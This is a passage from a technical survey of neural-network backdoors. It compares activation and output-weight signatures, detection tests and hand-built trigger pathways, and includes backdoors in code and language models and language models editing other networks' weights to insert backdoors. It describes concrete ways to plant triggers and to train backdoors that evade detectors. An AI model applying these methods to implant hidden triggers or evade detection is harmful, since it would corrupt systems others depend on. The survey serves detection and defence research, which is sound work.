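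*ArcGen* (2025) also finds that the results depend on architecture. In networks trained on ImageNet with patch triggers, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.94 for one architecture to 0.47 for another, slightly worse than guessing. A signature that is obvious in one architecture may be absent, or hard for gradient ascent to find, in another with the same kind of trigger.

A method that doesn't use logits also provides independent evidence that backdoors change the region of inputs assigned to the target class. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the plane through three clean images in pixel space and recorded the network's predicted label at each point of a grid extending far beyond the images. In clean networks, the classes of the three images covered much of the plane. In networks with any of seven backdoors, those regions shrank and the target class took over much of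 the surrounding area, although the researchers had not deliberately put a trigger at any grid point. These maps show how far the target's region extends, while the maximum margin measures the target's largest lead within it. Either can be abnormal without the other, since a class could win narrowly over a large area or by a wide margin in a small one.

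## How strongly internal units respond to the trigger

The target class can outscore the others by a wide margin either because the trigger changes the penultimate features a lot or because the output weights turn a modest change into a large gain in score. Researchers who know the trigger can measure the change in features directly by running the same images through the network with and without the trigger and comparing the activations. Patches tend to produce very large responses in a few units, but some triggers succeed just as often with responses barely above those to clean images.

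### Measuring a response

A convolutional layer slides each of its filters across the image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map, or channel. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel $k$ as

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert a_k(x) - a_k(\tilde x)\rVert_2 ,$$

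where $a_k(x)$ is the feature map for image $x$ and $D$ is a set of test images. The norm discards the sign of the change, so a channel that the trigger silences can score as high as one that it excites. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, average the signed difference instead. This keeps the direction, but a rise on some images can cancel a fall on others.

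A simpler measure is the largest activation anywhere in a feature map, compared between clean and triggered images.

Other studies measure a whole layer with a norm of its activations. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of their absolute values, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value. Suppose that a layer has 128 units, all with an activation of 1, and that a trigger raises one of them to 20. The $\ell_1$ norm rises by about 15%, the $\ell_2$ norm about doubles, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm grows twentyfold. If the trigger had raised every unit by 15%, all three norms would have risen by 15%. Comparing the increases in the three norms therefore shows how concentrated a response is.

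### Large responses to patches

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for the 128 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. The network was trained on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger, and the attack worked on 81.6% of triggered images. Adding the trigger increased the highest value of each of the three norms across the test images. The $\ell_\infty$ norm increased most, as it would if a few units responded strongly.

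Zheng and colleagues found a similar concentration in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor. In some layers, a few channels had a TAC far above the rest. Most of these channels also had a high upper bound on their Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the channel's output to the change in the image that caused it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the bound is

$$\lVert w_k\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W_i),$$

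where $w_k$ holds the channel's weights and $\sigma(W_i)$ is the most that layer $i$'s weights can stretch any input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so within a layer the ranking depends only on the channels' own weights. A channel with large weights can turn a small patch into a large activation.

The bound only loosely indicates what a trigger does. It covers the worst possible change to the image, which may not look like the trigger, and multiplying the layers' maximum stretches can greatly overstate the true constant. *BAN* (2024), a paper on another detection method, adds that Zheng and colleagues do not work out how each channel's constant relates to the whole network's.

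In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of triggers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with eleven attacks, including patches, warps, photo filters and image-specific noise. In each network's twelfth layer, they selected the 1% of units that contributed most to the output on triggered images, as estimated by a method called SHAP. They then recorded these units on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images and compressed the activations into plots. In all eleven backdoored networks, the clean and triggered images formed separate groups, and activations were much larger on the triggered ones.

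Selecting units for their importance on triggered images favours units that respond to the trigger. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure on a clean network, using the patch as a dummy trigger. The two groups were indistinguishable, so neither the patch nor the selection was enough to produce the gap. The plots still cover only the selected 1% of units in one layer. The gap was also less clear for WaNet's slight warp, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the warp's resemblance to natural features.

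### The chessboard exception

In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) plotted the maximum activation of each feature map for two CIFAR-10 backdoors. The triggers were a random 3-by-3-pixel patch and the faint chessboard also used in *MM-BD*'s tests. The patch pushed many maxima far above their clean levels, while the chessboard raised them only slightly. Yet the average attack success rate was 99.4% for the patch and 99.3% for the chessboard.

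The chessboard changes any one pixel only slightly, but the changes add up. If it raises half of an image's 3,072 pixel values by 3/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the total is about 18. The patch covers only 27 values, so its total change is at most 27.

A maximum may also understate how much a repeated pattern like the chessboard affects the logits, because many networks average each feature map before the final layer. In a map with 16 positions, a rise of 0.1 at every position increases the average by 0.1, and so does a rise of 1.6 at a single position. But the maximum rises by only 0.1 in the first case and by as much as 1.6 in the second. Wang and colleagues' plots do not show how much of the chessboard's success this explains.

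### Many small shifts

The trigger contribution, $(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta$, is the sum of the weighted changes in all the penultimate features, so no single feature has to change much, even after averaging.

Suppose a network has 512 penultimate features. Each feature's truck and dog weights differ by 0.1, with the truck weight larger for some features and the dog weight larger for others. Dog leads by 7 points on the clean image.

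| Change in the features | Largest change in one feature | Trigger contribution |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 0.15 in truck's favour | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| All 512 shift by 0.15 in random directions | 0.15 | typically about 0.3, for or against truck |
| All 512 shift by 0.15 in truck's favour | 0.15 | 7.7 |
| One feature shifts by 76.8 in truck's favour | 76.8 | 7.7 |

If these features normally vary by 0.5 from one image to another, a shift of 0.15 in any one of them would not stand out. But when all 512 shifts line up with the output weights, together they overcome dog's lead. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. A search for unusually active units would find the trigger in the last row but miss the trigger in the row above, although both change the gap between truck and dog by the same amount.

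Spreading the change is also the most economical way to override the clean evidence. If $d = w_t - w_s$ and the source class leads by $L$, the shortest shift that closes the gap is

$$s = \frac{L}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d .$$

When every feature moves in proportion to its weight difference, each of the 512 features in the invented network shifts by about 0.14, and the total change has a length of about 3.1. A single feature would have to shift by 70 to have the same effect.

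Iwahana and colleagues calculated a more demanding version of this shift for real networks. For each class, they looked for the shortest single shift in the penultimate features that would make that class beat all others on every image in a clean sample. Like the trigger in the earlier linear model, this shift has to overcome the clearest clean image. In a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the shift for the target class closely resembled the average change that the real trigger made, feature by feature.

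The target class also needed an unusually short shift. Across six CIFAR-10 attacks, its shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the mean of the ten classes, while the next-shortest was never more than 0.55 below the mean. With ten classes, no shift can be more than 3 standard deviations below the mean. In a clean network, the shortest shift was 1.48 below.

A trigger that makes only a small change to the image can still cause a large change in the features, because the layers in between can amplify it, as the Lipschitz constants allow. Iwahana and colleagues therefore can't conclude that the change in the features must be small just because the change to the image is. Their measurements are also consistent with the large responses to patches. The target's shift is short compared with the shifts that other classes need, but it could still be large compared with a particular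 unit's normal activation.

An attacker who controls training can make the responses smaller. Cheng and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks with a patch backdoor and a penalty on the squared difference between clean and triggered activations in every layer. As they raised the weight of the penalty from 0 to 100, the measured difference fell from 0.1108 to 0.0015. Because the measure is squared, the typical difference in activation fell by a factor of about 9. The attack success rate remained at 100%, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.4%. Capping the activations stopped the attack in all five networks, so the small remaining difference still mattered.

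*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes another way to spread the response. Backdoor training normally gives the units that detect the trigger much larger weights. The proposed attack shrinks those weights at the end of every epoch, so the network learns to distribute the backdoor across many units instead of a few.

### Units that respond to both

A simple picture of a backdoor has some units for the trigger and others for ordinary features. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested how separate the two groups are. They listed the $k$ most active penultimate units on clean images and the $k$ most active on triggered ones, then calculated

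$$\text{NSR} = 1 - \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|},$$

where $N_c$ and $N_t$ are the two lists. This neuron-separation ratio is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no unit in common. It was 0.03 in clean networks and between 0.54 and 0.65 in networks with six kinds of backdoor. The trigger clearly changes which units are most active, but a ratio of 0.54 to 0.65 also means that between 52% and 63% of the units on one list are on the other.

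The lowest of the six ratios, 0.54, comes from an attack that trains the network to make clean and triggered features indistinguishable. Pang and colleagues suggest that more effective attacks have higher ratios, but their results only loosely support this. The attack with the highest ratio, which uses reflections as triggers, was among the weaker attacks in their tests with mostly transparent triggers.

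The ratio shows only whether a unit is on both lists. A unit that is among the most active on clean images might respond more strongly to the trigger, less strongly or not at all. Wang and colleagues' plots give some of this detail. Some feature maps had large maxima for both clean and triggered images, and Wang and colleagues describe these maps as shared between the two tasks.

Facial triggers seem to combine strong responses with extensive sharing. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, trained eight face-recognition networks whose triggers were photo filters, such as one that makes a face look younger, or natural expressions, such as a smile. In all eight, several penultimate units responded strongly to the trigger. But when the researchers grouped images by their overall pattern of penultimate activations, six of the triggers were almost impossible to separate from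 clean images. The younger-face filter fooled the network 95% of the time, yet the grouping identified only 10% of the images that carried it. The researchers' explanation is that the trigger covers the whole face, so its features and the genuine ones produce the activations together. (The figures for natural expressions are rough, because each comes from only ten triggered test images.)

### Whether the responding units cause the override

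A unit can respond strongly to the trigger without driving the decision. If a unit's output weights for truck and dog are equal, raising its activation by 50 does not change the gap between the two scores. Later units may cancel a large response in an earlier layer or be unaffected by it. A patch's edges and colours can also excite units in any network, even one without a backdoor.

To test whether a unit plays a causal role, researchers have to change it and observe the output. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks with six backdoors. They measured how much each removal raised the loss on clean images with their true labels and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some filters harmed only the backdoor, removing others harmed only ordinary classification,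 and removing hybrid filters harmed both. The harm to both is stronger evidence that the backdoor and ordinary classification share filters than a large activation on both kinds of image.

However, removing one filter at a time can miss important ones. Suppose the target leads by 20 points on a triggered image and one filter supplies 10 of them. Without that filter, the target still leads by 10, and the loss rises from almost zero to about 0.00005. The filter would look irrelevant even though it supplied half the lead. In the invented network with 512 small shifts, removing any one feature would reduce the trigger's effect by only 0.015 points, so no unit would look important.

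Removing many units together avoids some of this problem. Xu and colleagues removed units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer if their response exceeded a threshold. When the threshold was the largest activation on clean images, about 32, the attack still succeeded at a high rate. Lowering it to 7 reduced attack success from 81.6% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.2%. The most active units therefore accounted for only part of the attack.

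Removing the channels with the largest weights, as Zheng and colleagues propose, gives mixed results. When Iwahana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, it reduced a patch attack's success from 100% to 33% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. In the WaNet network, clean accuracy fell to 10%, so the removed channels were evidently essential to ordinary classification. Attack success rose to 100%, presumably because the damaged network assigned every image to the target class.

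Fine-pruning removes the units that are least active on clean images and then retrains the network. This should reliably disable a backdoor that relies only on otherwise silent units. For ordinary patch backdoors on CIFAR-10, however, reported attack success rates after fine-pruning vary widely: 3.5% for Cheng and colleagues, about 10% for Pang and colleagues, 86% for Wang and colleagues, and 100% for Iwahana and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to shared feature maps, which fine-pruning leaves in place. Retraining complicates the comparison, because in Cheng and colleagues' tests it reduced attack success to 9.8% without any pruning.

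Pang and colleagues' results suggest that the separation between units matters. Fine-pruning lowered the neuron-separation ratio to between 0.18 and 0.27 for four attacks, and their success rates fell to between 10% and 13%. For the other two attacks, the ratio remained at 0.37 and 0.38, and success rates stayed above 70%. Both attacks optimise the backdoor over all the units instead of a selected few, which may be why removing units with low activation on clean inputs had so little effect.

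## Output weights that favour the target class

In the invented classifier, the trigger unit helps truck only because its output weight is +1.5 for truck and −0.5 for dog. An attacker who poisons the data influences those weights only through training. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) argue that poisoning raises the average weight in the target class's row of the final layer, $w_t$. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) If they are right, a defender can find a backdoor by inspecting the final layer's weights, without running the network on any images.

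### What poisoned images do to the target row

For a training image $x$ with label $y$, one step of gradient descent on the usual loss changes the row of class $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[y=i] - p_i(x)\big)\, f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i(x)$ the probability that the network gives class $i$. The bracket is positive for the labelled class and negative for every other class. Each row therefore gains a multiple of the features of images that carry its label and loses a multiple of the features of all other images.

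In clean training, only dogs have the label "dog". In poisoned training, the images labelled "truck" include dogs, cats and ships with the trigger added, which keep most of their ordinary features. The truck row of the output weights then gains features from every class, while each of the other rows gains features only from its own class.

Averaging the update over the $d$ features turns this into a prediction about a single number per class:

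$$\Delta \bar w_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[y=i] - p_i(x)\big)\,\bar f(x), \qquad \bar w_i = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}.$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the image's average feature value. After a ReLU it can't be negative, so whether an image raises or lowers a row's average depends only on its label. If features can take either sign, the sign of $\bar f(x)$ can vary between images, and we can't use this argument to predict the row's average.

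Suppose that an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, and that every image has an average feature value of 1. The training set has 100 clean images per class and 50 poisoned ones labelled "truck". In units of $\eta$, each row's average weight gains 90 from clean images of its own class and loses 90 from those of the other nine, so these changes cancel out. The poisoned images add 45 to the truck row's average and subtract 5 from each of the others, so the same updates boost truck and suppress the other classes. The gains and losses always balance because the brackets sum to zero over the classes.

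However, 50 extra photographs of real trucks would have the same effect at this step. To distinguish the two cases, Fields and colleagues also argue that the trigger has to override every other class, so they expect the target row to have a large product with features from all of them. But truck must still score below dog on a dog photograph without the trigger, so the trigger's contribution has to be large, not the product with ordinary dog features.

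The gradient argument therefore predicts the direction of the shift but not its size. If a trigger works through one unit out of 512, raising that unit's truck weight by 1.5 raises the row's average by only 0.003.

### The Q statistic

To decide whether one row stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. They sort the average row weights and compute

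$$Q = \frac{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(C-1)}}{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(1)}},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\bar w_{(C)}$ the largest average and $\bar w_{(1)}$ the smallest. $Q$ is the gap between the top two classes as a share of the whole range. Rescaling every weight leaves it unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every weight.

In an invented example, a network has eight classes whose average weights, in thousandths, are −10, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −2 and 8. The gap between the two highest averages is 10 and the range is 18, so $Q$ is 0.56. With eight values, the standard threshold for 90% confidence is 0.468, so the test flags the network and identifies the top class as the target. But an unusually low average can hide an unusually high one by widening the range. If the lowest average were −20 instead of −10, $Q$ would fall to 0.36 and the network would pass.

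### Results on image classifiers

The largest test used networks from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* dataset contains 1,104 classifiers of synthetic traffic signs. Half are backdoored, with triggers that attack one class, two classes or every class. Fields and colleagues examined 502 clean networks and 174 backdoored ones. They considered only triggers that attack every class, which probably explains why they left out about two thirds of the backdoored networks.

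The triggers were either coloured polygons, pasted onto the sign, or Instagram-style filters over the whole image. The paper's tables of error rates give these trade-offs:

| Trigger | Clean networks wrongly flagged | Backdoored networks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon patch | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon patch | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon patch | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
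| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The paper gives two different miss rates for filters. In the text, a threshold of 0.3 misses 2% of backdoored networks and flags 9% of clean ones, but the table lists 16.3% missed at the same false-alarm rate. A poster by Fields and colleagues reports 85% accuracy on filters at 9% false positives, which agrees with the table. The 2% is probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from the patches, where a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% and flagged 3.8%. The paper's headline figure of 98% detection also matches the patch result and doesn't hold for filters.

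These thresholds came from the distribution of $Q$ in the tested networks. For a network with ten or fewer classes, the threshold in the standard table is at least 0.412, so a defender without reference networks would miss more backdoors than the best rows suggest.

$Q$ tended to rise with the share of poisoned training data. The correlation was 0.27 for patches and 0.51 for filters, so the poisoned share accounts for about 7% and 26% of the variation in $Q$. Fields and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect, but they correlated $Q$ with the amount of poison, not with attack success.

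They also describe the poisoned share, up to 50%, as a fraction of all the training data, but NIST defines it as a fraction of the target class's images. If 15 classes were equally common before poisoning and half of the target class's images were poisoned, only about 6% of all the training data would be poisoned. The target class would also be twice as large as the others, so the correlation may partly reflect class imbalance.

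On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, the test separated 20 clean networks from 40 backdoored ones without error. The triggers ranged from 2-by-2 to 12-by-12 pixels, and the attacker poisoned 10% to 50% of the data. GTSRB is unbalanced, with 210 to 2,250 images per class, yet the clean networks that the researchers plotted had no notable outlier. In the backdoored networks, the target row stood out whether the target class was among the rarest or the most common.

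That is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that imbalance is not the whole explanation. GTSRB has about 39,000 training images, so even 10% poisoning adds more images to the target class than the largest class originally had. A poisoned training set with equal class sizes, like the one Wang and colleagues built to check the maximum margin, would be a better control.

### A higher average without larger weights

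A row can have a high average and still be short. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) has an average of 1 and a length of 2, while (3, −3, 2, −2) has an average of 0 and a length of about 5.1. The target's row in a backdoored network seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) found that this row was consistently shorter than the others in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. This doesn't conflict with the earlier bound on linear classifiers, which applies to the difference $w_t - w_s$, not to $w_t$ alone.

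The analysis starts from neural collapse, the tendency of the rows of the output weight matrix to become equally long and evenly spread when training continues well past zero training error. Poisoning disturbs this symmetry. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of the row lengths was 0.9% of their mean in a clean network, 1.7% with 1% poisoning and 5.3% with 5% poisoning. The distortion is measurable at low poisoning rates and grows with the amount of poison. The average row weight also tends to grow.

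Backdoored networks don't have larger weights overall, either. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, expected that they would, because a network has to react strongly to a small trigger. In a later set of TrojAI image classifiers, the weight norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that a detector using them did no better than chance. A classifier trained on the norms of individual layers reached 64% accuracy.

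The shift in the average also depends on the trigger and architecture. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a handful of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target row's weights were clearly higher in three of them. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the weights were not clearly higher, but the target class had the largest bias. A bias acts like the weight on a feature that always equals 1, so the gradient from every poisoned image raises it too. In two other networks, with the Bpp and ISSBA triggers, the target row had a long tail of negative weights that lowered its average.

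Yu and colleagues reason that a trigger that changes the features a lot gives training a clear direction in which to enlarge the target's row of weights. When the change is small, enlarging the whole row helps little and may harm clean accuracy, so training adjusts particular weights or raises the bias instead. Their detector combines several statistics of the final layer. It caught 97.2% of more than 5,000 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of clean ones. This suggests that the final layer usually contains some trace of the backdoor, though often not the one that $Q$ measures.

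A related method probes the final layers with random numbers in place of image features. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, use values between 0 and 1 for networks with non-negative features, such as VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. For a single linear layer with $d$ features, the average logit over many such probes is

$$\mathbb E[w_c\cdot h + b_c] = \frac d2\,\bar w_c + b_c ,$$

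so the probes recover the average row weight and add the bias that $Q$ ignores. For networks with signed features, the researchers draw the probes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The average logit is then just $b_c$, and the average row weight drops out, as the gradient argument would lead one to expect. The method also uses other statistics of the responses, and it detected 99.0% of over 6,000 backdoored networks while flagging 2.1% of clean ones.

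### Backdoors that leave the average unchanged

The average weight in the target class's row can rise without becoming the highest. Fields and colleagues examined networks backdoored with TrojanNN, an attack that creates a trigger to strongly activate chosen units in a trained network, then retrains the later layers. In two speech-recognition networks, the target's average rose and every other class's fell, making the target an obvious outlier. In a network that estimates people's ages, the averages moved in the same directions, but the test missed the backdoor because the target's average had started unusually low and changed fairly little. A defender could have seen the change by comparing the network with a clean copy, but the method is meant for cases where no such copy exists.

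An attacker who controls training can also suppress the shift. Fields and colleagues added a penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the overall average, then trained ten GTSRB networks at each of several penalty strengths. The target row no longer stood out from the others. Attack success fell only from 99.1% to 98.3%, and clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8%. However, the penalty left a different trace, because a large group of target weights had nearly the same small negative value.

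A backdoor can work without any change to the final layer. Gu, Javidi and colleagues fixed that layer's weights in a random symmetric arrangement before training, then poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. The attack still worked on 90.7% of triggered images, compared with 95.1% when the final layer was trained. The earlier layers evidently learned to shift the features in a direction that the fixed weights already favoured. Growth in the target row is therefore one way for training to produce a large trigger contribution, but a trigger can override clean evidence without it.

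The clearest negative result comes from language models that analyse computer code. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) plotted the weights in the two output rows of backdoored versions of CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+, and found no shift towards the target class in any of them. The models were trained to decide either whether a program is safe or vulnerable, or whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The attacker poisoned 2–5% of the training data, using a line of code that has no effect or a renamed variable as the trigger. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on the code-comparison task.

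They suggest that large models spread the backdoor over many weights, and that these triggers are subtle enough to need only small changes. To concentrate the effect, they retrained four models with every layer frozen except the classifier. They still found no shift, although renamed variables produced the attacker's answer in 61–74% of cases. Model size does not explain this result well, because training could not spread the backdoor into the frozen layers.

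The frozen models are a weak test, though. They classified only about 55% of clean programs correctly, little better than guessing, so some of the apparent attack successes could be ordinary mistakes. The inserted line of code worked in only 10–25% of cases.

Another likely reason is that transformers usually pass signed values to the classifier, so the assumption behind the shift doesn't hold. The tasks also have only two classes, so poisoned programs can come from only one non-target class. $Q$ is useless in that setting because, with two rows, the gap equals the range and $Q$ is always 1. Hussain and colleagues instead compared the curves by eye, which could miss a small shift.

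### Conditions for the signature

TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), keeps the finding but states it narrowly. It says that universal triggers generally leave a detectable excess of positive weight in the target's row, particularly when the final features come from a non-negative function such as a ReLU. It adds that normal variation differs between architectures and datasets, so a defender gets better results by setting the threshold from a large collection of clean and backdoored networks. (This part of the report describes the work of the University of California San Diego team, which includes Fields, so it isn't an independent assessment.)

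The report gives a less favourable assessment of weight analysis as a whole. These methods are fast and work best on small models when reference networks are available, but their performance falls significantly on large, complex models. One team found this decline while holding the dataset and trigger type fixed. However, the report notes that larger models also produce more measurements for the detector to learn from, so it needs more example networks, and the decline may not come entirely from better-hidden backdoors. According to the report, methods that reconstruct the trigger were arguably the most successful in the programme.

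It is therefore reasonable to expect a raised average in the target row only under certain conditions. The final features must be non-negative, because otherwise an image's label doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the average. The trigger must also work on images from every class. With a source-specific trigger, the correctly labelled triggered images lower the target row's average, and in a clean-label attack, images from other classes do nothing to raise it. Finally, there must be enough poisoned examples to move the average beyond its normal variation, and no study here establishes how many are needed. Judging by the age classifier, the number seems to depend partly on where the target row's average started.

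## Backdoor pathways built or amplified by hand

Several groups have built the pathway by hand to test whether strong internal responses and output weights cause the override. They take a network trained on clean data and edit its weights to add a trigger detector and connect it to the target logit. If the network then predicts the attacker's class when the trigger is present, a detector and a connection are enough to cause the override, and poisoned training is only one way to produce them.

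### A detector one channel wide

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a tiny network, usually one channel wide, to output about 0 for ordinary images and a large value $a$, such as 20, when the trigger is present. They replaced an equally narrow slice of an ordinary classifier with this trigger detector and cut its connections to the rest of the classifier. The detector's output feeds the target logit with a weight of 1 and every other logit with a weight of 0. In VGG-16, a standard image network, the detector takes up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity.

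On a triggered image, the detector therefore raises the target logit by about $a$ and leaves the other logits unchanged. The network predicts the target class if $a$ exceeds the largest lead that any other class has over the target in the rest of the network. In the invented classifier, a detector output of 20 would give scores of 21 for truck, 8 for dog and 5 for cat. The override comes entirely from boosting the target logit. The rest of the network never trained on the trigger, so it cannot have learned to suppress its dog features when the trigger appears. The clean evidence still reaches the final layer, apart from what the patch covers, but the boosted target logit outweighs it.

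| Network | Dataset | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.6 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.6 |

These are medians of ten trials. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues attacked ten separately trained networks of each architecture and chose the slice without looking at the network's weights. The override therefore doesn't depend on anything special in the original network. The loss of accuracy depends on the network's width, because the attack removes a working channel and a narrow network has fewer channels.

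In the first version of the attack in *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained the detector to output 100. Across ten VGG-16 networks, the average success rate rose from 0.77% before the edit to 96.01% after it. A contribution of 100 should overcome almost any lead, so the attack probably failed on the remaining 4% of images because the detector did not respond, rather than because the clean evidence was unusually strong.

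In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a backdoor that needs no retraining on poisoned data, but their method changes the network's architecture. Qi and colleagues' detector fits inside the existing architecture. Gu and colleagues had rejected a separate detector network because it would not meet that restriction.

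### Separate responses first, then amplify them

Hong and colleagues mostly modify the network's existing units. Some of these units respond a little differently when the trigger is present, but in a clean network this barely affects the output. To measure the difference, the researchers fit one normal distribution to a unit's activations on clean images and another to its activations on triggered ones. The separation is 1 minus the area where the two curves overlap. The researchers change the weights feeding a few chosen units until the separation exceeds 0.99, then strengthen those units' connections to the target logit.

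A simple calculation shows why the separation has to come first. Suppose that a unit has activation $a_0$ on clean images and $a_1$ on triggered ones, and that it adds to the target logit with weight $w$ and affects no other logit. Without this unit, the source class leads the target by between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, depending on the image. Clean predictions survive if $w a_0 < L_{\min}$, and the trigger always wins if $w a_1 > L_{\max}$. Some weight satisfies both conditions only if

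$$\frac{a_1}{a_0} > \frac{L_{\max}}{L_{\min}} .$$

With leads of 2 to 12 points, the unit has to respond more than six times as strongly to triggered images as to clean ones. If the ratio is smaller, any weight large enough for the trigger to win every time also changes some clean predictions. (Lowering the target's bias could cancel the clean response, but only if that response were about the same for every image.)

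In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues describe a failed attempt without this step. They looked for units in a face-recognition network that responded to an arbitrary trigger and increased those units' weights in the last layer. Accuracy on clean faces fell from about 78% to 65%, and the attack worked on only 64% of triggered faces. They explain that many units responded slightly to the trigger, but none responded much more than the others.

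With the separation step, Hong and colleagues reached at least 96% success on four datasets and four architectures, while clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. On MNIST, a square trigger worked every time and clean accuracy fell from 97% to 95%. These figures exclude combinations where the trigger was unsuitable or where neither editing nor poisoning produced a working backdoor. For CIFAR-10 and face recognition, the researchers also adjusted the trigger to suit the units, so the separation did not come from the edited weights alone.

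Ordinary networks have room for such a pathway because many of their units are nearly redundant. Hong and colleagues found that they could manipulate about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network, one at a time, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. They add that an attacker can change the target class by connecting the same units to a different logit. The units that detect the trigger are thus separate from the weights that determine the target class, although all the reported attacks used the same target label.

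### How small a pathway can be

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), five language models edited the weights of other networks from written instructions, without seeing task data or running the networks. All five gave a small MNIST classifier a backdoor that worked on 100% of triggered test images, with no measured change in its clean accuracy of 94.99%. GPT-6 Astra changed only six of the classifier's about 235,000 parameters. Poisoned training had a similar success rate, 99.82%, but changed over 200,000 parameters.

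Larger networks were harder to edit. Four of the five language models succeeded with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. GPT-6 Astra's edit lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights and also reached 100% success, but its edit lowered clean accuracy to 69% and raised the share of clean images from other classes assigned to the target from 1% to 24%. The edit evidently raised the target's score even without the trigger, so the 100% success rate partly reflects a general bias toward the target.

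Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping just one bit in a full-precision model is enough to create a working backdoor. According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), earlier attacks that flip bits in a deployed network mostly alter the last classification layer, where a changed weight acts directly on a logit.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem with the same two ingredients for language models, where the competing outputs are tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. The proof assumes that a linear boundary separates the model's internal state on the trigger from its states on ordinary text. An attacker can then edit a unit to respond to the trigger alone and make its contribution large enough to close the score gap between the attacker's token and every other token. In an 8-billion-parameter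 model, editing seven of the more than 12,000 units in one layer produced the attacker's output in at least 98.8% of triggered tests.

### Triggers optimised for chosen units

An attacker can also choose the unit first and design the trigger to suit it. In Liu and colleagues' main method, which Fields and colleagues tested under the name TrojanNN, the attacker searches for pixel values inside a fixed trigger region that maximize a chosen unit's activation. The attacker then retrains the later layers to connect that unit to the target class. This method directly designs only the first half of the pathway, because the output weights still come from training on triggered images.

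To test whether the unit's response matters, they compared a unit with strong connections to the previous layer with one picked at random:

| Result | Well-connected unit | Random unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before and after optimising the trigger | 0 and 107 | 0 and 0 |
| Accuracy on clean faces | 71.7% | 57.3% |
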